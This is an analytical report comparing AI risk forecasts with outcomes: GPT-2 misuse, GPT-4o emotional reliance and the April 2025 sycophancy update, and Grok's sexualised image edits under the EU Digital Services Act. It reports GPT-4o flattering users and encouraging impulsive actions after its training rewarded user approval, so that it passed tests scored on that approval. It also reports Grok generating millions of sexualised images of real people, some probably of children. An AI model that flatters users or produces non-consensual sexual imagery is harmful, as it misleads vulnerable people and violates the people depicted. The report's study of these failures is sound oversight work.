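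That headline reflects another interpretation. Six months after the announcement, the magazine identified GPT-2 to its readers by a misuse that OpenAI had not yet observed. The uses it had observed were more ordinary, such as completing programmers' code and correcting grammar. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage had also prompted the talk of misuse on the forums they watched. OpenAI's warning was meant to keep the model from adversaries, but for a few weeks it drew their attention to the model. The February list of possible effects covers what people might do with the model but not what they might do on hearing that it was dangerous.

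### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, through an API, which let developers' programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could not observe how people used downloaded copies of GPT-2, but it could examine what its GPT-3 customers were doing, and it learned much more about misuse.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. The two examples given are spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

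The examples show different kinds of error. OpenAI listed spam in 2019 but misjudged its importance relative to political deception. Racist role-play was missing from the list, although Solaiman and colleagues had counted games and chatbots among GPT-2's beneficial uses. People who acted out racist fantasies treated the text generator as a partner in a game, much as players of legitimate games did. They did not have to defeat the technology or pass its output off as human. To foresee this, OpenAI would have had to ask what people might enjoy doing with the model in private, but its threat analysis was about people who wanted to deceive or attack someone else.

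OpenAI also built its rules and detection systems around the dangers it had forecast, and it was slower to act on some abuse for which it had no clear policy. Because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, it limited the length of GPT-3's output. A trial with longer outputs then showed that the limits made little difference to rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. Such an error does more harm than one in an environmental statement that nobody reads, because it leads staff to work on the wrong risks.

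OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so the proportions are unknown. People running influence operations also have more reason to hide than spammers do, and some may have escaped notice.

### Which misuses arrived

Since early 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on accounts it bans, and other developers do the same. Together with the 2022 write-up, these reports contain examples of all four misuses on the 2019 list.

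Spam had appeared by 2022. Impersonation is prominent in the February 2026 report. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises how people used ChatGPT and other tools while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Some of the accounts OpenAI banned were linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described fake social-media comments, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Misleading journalism followed in October, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described Russian and Iranian operations that worked through invented journalists and a think tank.

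States and criminals both appear in these cases. In 2019 OpenAI judged that well-resourced groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe. The first judgment has held up well. Such groups are now easier to observe, at least when they use a model that runs on the developer's computers, though OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may move between several companies' models.

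Other misuses had no counterpart on the 2019 list. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation that seems to have originated in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, has chapters on cyber operations, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse, as well as on influence operations and fraud. It lists commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions among the users. GPT-2 could not have done most of this work, so an assessment of it can fairly leave such misuses out, but the 2019 list would have been a poor guide for assessing a 2026 model.

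The record on cyberattacks also shows how quickly a correct finding can become outdated. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that attackers were getting novel offensive capabilities from its models. Eleven months later, Anthropic described a shift from AI assisting in cyber operations to AI orchestrating them. It emphasized that attackers could now work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

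None of these reports can show how common a misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. Its report has forty pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, but these page counts don't show how many people each one targeted. Each developer also sees only the misuse of its own services. It is also uncertain when a misuse began, because a company may detect and publish a case long afterwards.

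The cases are more informative about whether easily produced text was enough to make propaganda work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation with a website, misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty". It seems to have reached relatively small audiences, even though its operators could produce as much text as they liked. Solaiman and colleagues had partly expected this. In their 2019 report, they took some reassurance from the fact that platforms catch malicious accounts largely by signals other than the text, such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts. However, the evidence comes from operations that somebody caught, and a successful one may still be running.

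### Covert deception in elections

Howard had been more specific than OpenAI about politics. He thought the most likely abuse was a foreign power spending money to expand its existing disinformation campaigns, for example to change the result of an election. OpenAI's announcement drew a related connection to deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that show people doing or saying things they did not. By the 2024 elections, people commonly combined the two concerns and warned that hidden operators would flood voters with convincing fakes.

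It is hard to test that warning against 2024, because counts of known deepfakes include only those that somebody noticed. A low count could mean that deepfakes were rare or that they were well hidden. Advertising records are more complete, but they cover paid promotion rather than covert deception. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts that year's spending at more than 3,000 times the level of the 2024 cycle. This implies that campaigns spent less than about $63,000 in 2024, a negligible amount for an American election. The amount of covert deception that year remains uncertain.

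In the 2026 midterms, the main users of generative AI were campaigns and political groups that bought advertisements. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) put spending on these advertisements at $80 million in early October. By the middle of the month, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had counted 220 of them and at least $137 million in spending, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the advertisements in Deck's final figures.

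These buyers did not hide behind invented journalists, but more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout blame a patchwork of state laws for much of the missing disclosure. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on the use of AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. A viewer could easily take such an image for a photograph of a real meeting.

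The forecasters were therefore more accurate about the harm than about who would cause it. They expected covert foreign actors, but most of the visible activity came from domestic campaigns, which had apparently come to see AI video as an ordinary production tool. This matters for policy because disclosure rules can address lawful advertisements, while software that detects networks of fake accounts cannot. We cannot tell from spending figures whether any of the advertisements changed a vote.

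### The five checks

| Check | GPT-2 misuse forecast, 2019 | Warnings of covert election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly: the model, but not the services OpenAI built on its successors | Partly: hidden fakes, but not paid advertising |
| Harm | Mostly: all four misuses arrived, but racist role-play was missing | Yes |
| Path | Partly: right about states and easy interfaces, silent on private users | Largely wrong for 2026 |
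| Size | No | No |
| Decision | Yes: a nine-month delay | Unclear |

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that OpenAI had been concerned primarily with intentional misuse and bias, and urged later researchers to consider more kinds of harm. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the technology's benefits but did not mention that users might come to rely on one emotionally. A forecaster who looks for bad intentions will tend to miss harms such as emotional reliance, which can arise without them.

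OpenAI could easily have forecast the scale of misuse better. For example, it could have predicted what share of the disinformation campaigns they removed platforms would trace to language models within two years of GPT-2's full release. The estimate would probably have been wrong, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to notice sooner if spammers and role-players were outnumbering propagandists.

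The GPT-2 forecast does best on the decision check, but this success makes the forecast harder to judge. If a company withholds a model and little misuse follows, the withholding may have worked or the danger may have been small. The replications help a little in distinguishing these explanations, because a determined abuser could have had a comparable model before November 2019, and the full version has been free to download since then.

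OpenAI has since cited GPT-2, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. The GPT-2 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI presented the delay as a trial that it might come to regret. But the company never recorded how much misuse it expected, so neither he nor OpenAI can use the forecast to show whether the nine-month delay was too long.

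## GPT-4o and emotional reliance: a risk named before it grew

In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* warned that people might come to depend emotionally on the model, which takes in and produces text, sound and images. OpenAI's GPT-2 forecast five years earlier had not included this harm. The company has since estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of such attachment, and it has twice withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Nine US states have sued OpenAI, and some of their allegations concern the same harm.

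### What OpenAI wrote in August 2024

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for almost three months when the system card came out. OpenAI devoted most of the card to the newest feature, a voice mode that only a limited group of users could then try. GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. For text and images, OpenAI reported no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

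The warning comes near the end, in section 5.1, which covers anthropomorphisation (attributing human traits to something that is not human) and emotional reliance. OpenAI thought GPT-4o's voice might increase the risk by making conversation feel more human. During early testing, some people spoke as if they were forming a bond with the model, for example by telling it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign" but showed a need to study how such effects develop over longer periods.

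OpenAI also wrote that people might form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembers details about its users and completes tasks for them could create "over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI said it planned to study emotional reliance further, including how voice combines with the model's other features.

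More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked with GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and anthropomorphism was one of the subjects on their list. They talked to it through the phone app, as a customer would, only in the last of four phases. This kind of testing can show that people talk to a model as if it were a friend, but it can't show how a year of such conversations affects them.

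The card also reports how OpenAI scored GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, which had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored "high" in any of them until safeguards brought the score down to "medium". Emotional reliance was not one of the four, so the framework had no rule for acting on it, however strong the evidence became.

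OpenAI assessed persuasion, another effect on people's minds, quite differently from emotional reliance. It set thresholds in advance and surveyed more than 3,800 people. A conversation with GPT-4o's voice shifted their opinions 65% as much as a conversation with a person did, and OpenAI rated the voice mode "low" for persuasion. For emotional reliance, it had a few remarks from testers and a plan to study it further.

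### A flattering update passes its tests

In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness. One of them, in April 2025, made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), contains admissions that the company had little reason to invent.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to prepare updates. The model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their weights shape how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data.

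Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check before release | What OpenAI learned |
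|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared sets of test questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users; no test for sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it |

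OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, even though a few testers were uneasy. The test could hardly have revealed a problem, because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up ratings and had just trained the model partly on those same ratings. A model trained to please the users who rate it will do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for them.

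OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could tell from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. During those few days the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour that OpenAI linked to emotional over-reliance.

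OpenAI had done part of what it promised in the card. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, and it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But neither subject was part of its launch process, so eight months after the warning a model could still pass every check without anyone measuring either one. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics such as A/B tests look good.

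OpenAI also said that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This matters more for forecasting than the technical fault does. If so, the mix of uses had changed after OpenAI wrote its tests, and the tests had not changed with it. But OpenAI gave no figures, and it added that such use had not been a primary focus at the time. Probably personal use had grown and OpenAI had also begun to look for it.

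### Who became attached, and whether voice was the cause

By then, OpenAI had published the research it had promised. In March 2025, five weeks before the flattering update, it released two studies with the MIT Media Lab on affective use, meaning use that involves emotional engagement. In one, OpenAI examined real ChatGPT conversations, and the other was a randomised trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI researchers Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) could not read users' private conversations, so they had a language model search more than 3 million of them for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They paid particular attention to "power users", people who were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also surveyed 4,076 users.

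Affective use was highly concentrated. Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most almost never showed any given sign of it. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage". Phang and colleagues warned that averages across the whole platform may not show effects on such a small group.

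The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested the suspicion about voice raised in the card. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished.

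Among people who used the chatbot equally, those in both voice groups reported slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than those who typed. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. The advantage faded with longer daily use. In all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

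This evidence goes against the card's main explanation. On the live platform, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which means voice may not have caused the attachment.

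The trial has serious limits, most of which its researchers pointed out. They had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Participants who were lonely to begin with may have used it more, in which case heavy use would be a result of loneliness as well as a possible cause. The average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and did so because they were instructed to and paid $100. Few people become intensely attached under those conditions, and 28 days may be too short for such an attachment to form.

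Who was studied matters even more for judging the forecast. OpenAI's platform study classified only power users' voice conversations, because the researchers expected real-time speech to be the feature most likely to encourage affective use. The guess in the card therefore shaped which conversations they studied, and someone who confided in ChatGPT only by typing would not have appeared in the main sample. Both studies also excluded users who reported being under 18, the group at the centre of much of the later litigation.

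### From a tester's remark to a percentage

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of users active in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap.

Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the estimates come to 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A use that is rare as a share of conversations can therefore still involve more than a million people.

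Neither figure is a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Some of the people counted would have been unwell without it, and a person may be strongly attached to a chatbot and come to no harm. The measurement is also fragile, because OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had no special attachment, those errors alone would amount to 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the estimate. OpenAI may also have missed people whose attachment did not show in what they wrote.

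In the same announcement, more than fourteen months after the system card, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The new test consists of conversations chosen because they are likely to draw a bad answer. GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, scored 0.507 in its August 2025 version and 0.976 in its 3 October version, according to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

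OpenAI raised the score from about half to nearly perfect in seven weeks. The speed suggests that the lack of a measure to aim at had been a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to score it. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on the sensitive conversations they reviewed.

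### Two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. The company regarded this as an upgrade, and its staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). But many users saw GPT-4o as a particular companion and reacted as if they had lost someone.

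Altman announced on the Sunday after the GPT-5 launch that GPT-4o would return. He seemed a little surprised, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He wrote that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. But OpenAI already had a hint of this from the November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues, in which both power users and ordinary voice users appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress.

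*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described a practical dependence, such as a creative business built around it, and some did both. One user wrote of the companion they had named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

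Lai also looked at what turned private grievances into a campaign. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% in posts that used words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief. The pattern suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger, though not the sadness, by letting people keep the old model for a while.

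The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical users. Some may also have exaggerated their grief for an audience. Lai's percentages therefore cannot show how common attachment was among all GPT-4o users.

The dispute continued after GPT-4o came back. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The switching was meant to protect people in distress, but it interrupted the conversations that attached users cared about most. Wu collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people were protesting about these changes in behaviour as well as access to the model.

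On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to customise their style. This time the retirement went ahead, though business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). Wu puts the model's time in ChatGPT at 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

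The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence that users were indifferent to GPT-4o than it seems. After the protests, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most users could not have chosen it. The share among those who could must have been higher. OpenAI did not say how many users the percentage represented, but 0.1% of 800 million would be 800,000 people. The figure also measures how many people still used the model, not how much some of them depended on it, which was the risk named in the card.

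OpenAI said it had previously brought GPT-4o back because subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to a new model, and because they liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In Lai's sample, companionship was about twice as common a theme as practical dependence. OpenAI may have described its subscribers accurately, since protesters are a different group, but its notice does not mention anyone who had thought of GPT-4o as a friend.

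### What the states allege

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. According to the Miami Herald, the state's 83-page complaint portrays ChatGPT as deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence. The state also accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

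On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They seek court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia had sued in September and that there are dozens of private suits.

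These are allegations, and they concern ChatGPT in general more than GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's further claims that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both figures could be right without answering the complaint, because OpenAI's own researchers had found that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which averages can hide.

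Part of the dispute is about intention. According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. OpenAI says the April flattery was an accident that it reversed within days, and the history of the update supports this. That history doesn't settle whether GPT-4o was too agreeable the rest of the time, a risk OpenAI had been discussing before April.

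The system card could help either side. OpenAI can show that it published the risk of emotional reliance in 2024, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid it altogether. The states can reply that OpenAI knew about the risk and that few parents read system cards. Courts would have to decide whether publication on a developer's website counts as telling consumers.

### Did OpenAI foresee it?

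| Check | The system card of August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Partly: close attention to voice, nothing new reported for text |
| Harm | Yes for emotional reliance; no for the distress of losing the model |
| Path | Weak: voice and memory, but not flattery or attachment to a single version |
| Size | No |
| Decision | Partly: research followed, but no standard test for reliance until October 2025 |

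There is a good case for the card. OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk when its only evidence was a few odd remarks from testers and when, by its own account, personal use was not yet common. It identified lonely people as a group the model might affect, and the trial later found that lonelier participants showed more emotion in their conversations. It also recognised that short tests could not settle the question, and then helped run a longer one.

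However, the warning was as vague as the environmental forecasts that no outcome could have contradicted. The card's main explanation for reliance, the model's voice, has fared badly in the only randomised test of it so far. In Section 5.1, OpenAI did not connect reliance with flattery by the model, or consider that people might grieve for one version when a better one replaced it.

The critics are right about path and size, and size was the easier of the two to fix. By March 2025 OpenAI had run its emotion classifiers on almost 400,000 conversations from October and November 2024, and it could have used them to estimate a baseline. It could then have published the share of users who showed signs of attachment and the level at which it would act. It published its first such estimate in October 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled from 400 million in February to 800 million that month,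 so the number of attached people would have doubled even if their share had stayed the same.

Better forecasts of the risk's path and size would probably not have prevented the flattering update. OpenAI could have tested whether a new version flattered people without knowing who would become attached, or how many. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and another of its documents described the related risk, but OpenAI tested for neither sycophancy nor that risk before release. The failure in August 2025 was more clearly one of foresight, since OpenAI misjudged what GPT-4o had come to mean to some of its users.

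The evidence in 2024 was too thin to say that OpenAI should have held GPT-4o back. It consisted of a handful of remarks about a model that people had been using for three months, and any threshold for blocking a release would have been arbitrary. Measuring emotional reliance regularly, without making releases depend on the results, would have been much easier to justify. By April 2025, OpenAI would have had several months of data on whether reliance was growing, and the staff who thought the new version felt slightly off would have had some figures to set beside the A/B test.

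## Grok on X: a system left out of the assessment

OpenAI chose to publish its warning about emotional reliance, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms in the European Union to look for harms of this type every year and report what they find. Elon Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, has published three of these reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of them mentions Grok, the chatbot developed by Musk's company xAI and integrated into X. At the turn of 2026, users generated an estimated three million sexualised images with Grok in eleven days, including altered photographs of real people.

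### What the act requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a yearly assessment of systemic risks from a platform's service and "its related systems". The platform must judge how severe and how probable each risk is, including the risk of gender-based violence.

The same article requires an assessment before the launch of any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. As PPC Land's *Systemic risk* notes, this makes a product launch a matter for the regulator. But the platform is the first to judge whether a new feature meets that test.

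Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Under Article 42, the platform sends its assessment to the European Commission and its national regulator on completion, and publishes it within three months of receiving the outside auditors' report, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over!* explains. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike the AI Act's Article 27, the DSA has already produced several rounds of reports, so outsiders can compare them with what happened.

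### Eleven days of image editing

X has been adding Grok to its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users could use it to write text, make images and add context to other people's posts. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, as TechSpot reported. On 29 December X launched a feature for altering photographs with a short written request, according to The Independent. Users mentioned Grok's account in a post to make a request, and the account posted the result on X. Many asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and most of those people were women.

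The most quoted estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online hate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and classified them with AI-assisted analysis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,338 probably showed children.

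Sampling error could shift the larger estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That is firmer than the evidence allows, because the Center's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and not every image that software classifies this way will meet a legal definition.

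The New York Times (2026) made its own estimate, which it called conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes a smaller set of images that the research group began collecting four days before the editing feature appeared.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, about 3 million |
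| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of about 20,000 images |

The percentages vary mainly because the groups counted different things. The Center's count for women alone was almost two million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so its three million is not a count of victims. But even by the lowest of these estimates, sexualising people was one of the main uses of the tool.

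### What X and xAI did about it

At first X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The company also said it removed such content, suspended accounts permanently and worked with the police. On 9 January it restricted the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits on using it to undress people in images.

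*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that under new rules Grok's account on X would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also block users from generating images of real people in such clothing wherever the law forbids it. The rules did not cover every version of Grok. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly went on making such edits after X had restricted them.

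In its first answer, X treated Grok as a neutral tool, like a camera. That is reasonable when deciding who should be punished for a particular image, but it is a weaker answer to the DSA, which makes a platform responsible for assessing risks from both the design of its service and the way people use it. X blocked the edits only sixteen days after launching the feature, which suggests that it could have included the block at launch.

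Vergnolle attributes the missing safeguards to a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs also accuse xAI of leaving out industry-standard safeguards. Courts have not settled these accusations, but a team that small would have had little time to study how people might misuse a new feature.

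### What X's reports cover

The third report, X (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025. For each harm, X estimated the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, from how probable and how severe the harm was. It then graded its safeguards and multiplied the two scores to get the residual risk, the risk that remains. These are its ratings for the two harms closest to the Grok case:

| | Child sexual abuse material | Gender-based violence |
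|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely to almost certain | Likely |
| Severity | High | High |
| Inherent risk | High | High |
| Safeguards | "Managed" | "Defined", a lower grade |
| Residual risk | Low | Medium |
| Priority | Tier 3, the lowest | Tier 2 |

The low rating for child abuse material therefore depends on X's opinion of its own safeguards. Some of those safeguards compare uploads with databases of known images, as does a tool X adopted to stop people from sharing intimate pictures without consent. These databases don't contain images a chatbot has just made. X also described scanning tools that may recognise new material, but it blacked out the details. It admitted that it had "no proactive enforcement" against non-consensual nudity, meaning it generally waited for someone to complain.

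X judged the reach of each harm largely from users' reports over the previous year. This is a sensible method for a stable platform, but it can't show what will happen when the platform adds a tool that itself makes the harmful content.

X wrote in the report that the spread of generative AI had made illegal images more likely, and that people might distribute them on its platform. It also mentioned a few incidents, on X and elsewhere, that suggested AI tools could increase gender-based violence. X was right about the harm, but it wrote about AI mostly as an outside development, even though its own chatbot, Grok, had already been making images for users for some time.

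In X's defence, the report's period ended six months before the editing feature appeared, so no yearly report could have assessed that feature. X wrote the first report, dated September 2023, before it deployed Grok. Vergnolle's criticism therefore applies to the second and third reports, and mostly to Grok's earlier functions. The events of December don't prove that X's low rating was wrong for the year it covered.

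X may have assessed Grok before launch. It stated in 2025 that it had a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact and had followed it, but its published report shows no result for Grok. X blacked out most of the figures in that report, including the numbers of suspended accounts and removed posts, so outsiders cannot check its ratings. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for refusing a journalist access to an X risk report, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

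### The Commission's case

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X carried out a separate assessment before deploying those functions and sent it to the Commission. The Commission also widened an investigation from December 2023 to cover X's planned switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

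That older investigation had already led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026. The plan appears to concern the fined breaches rather than Grok. In early December 2026, Vergnolle described the outcome of the Grok investigation as still to come.

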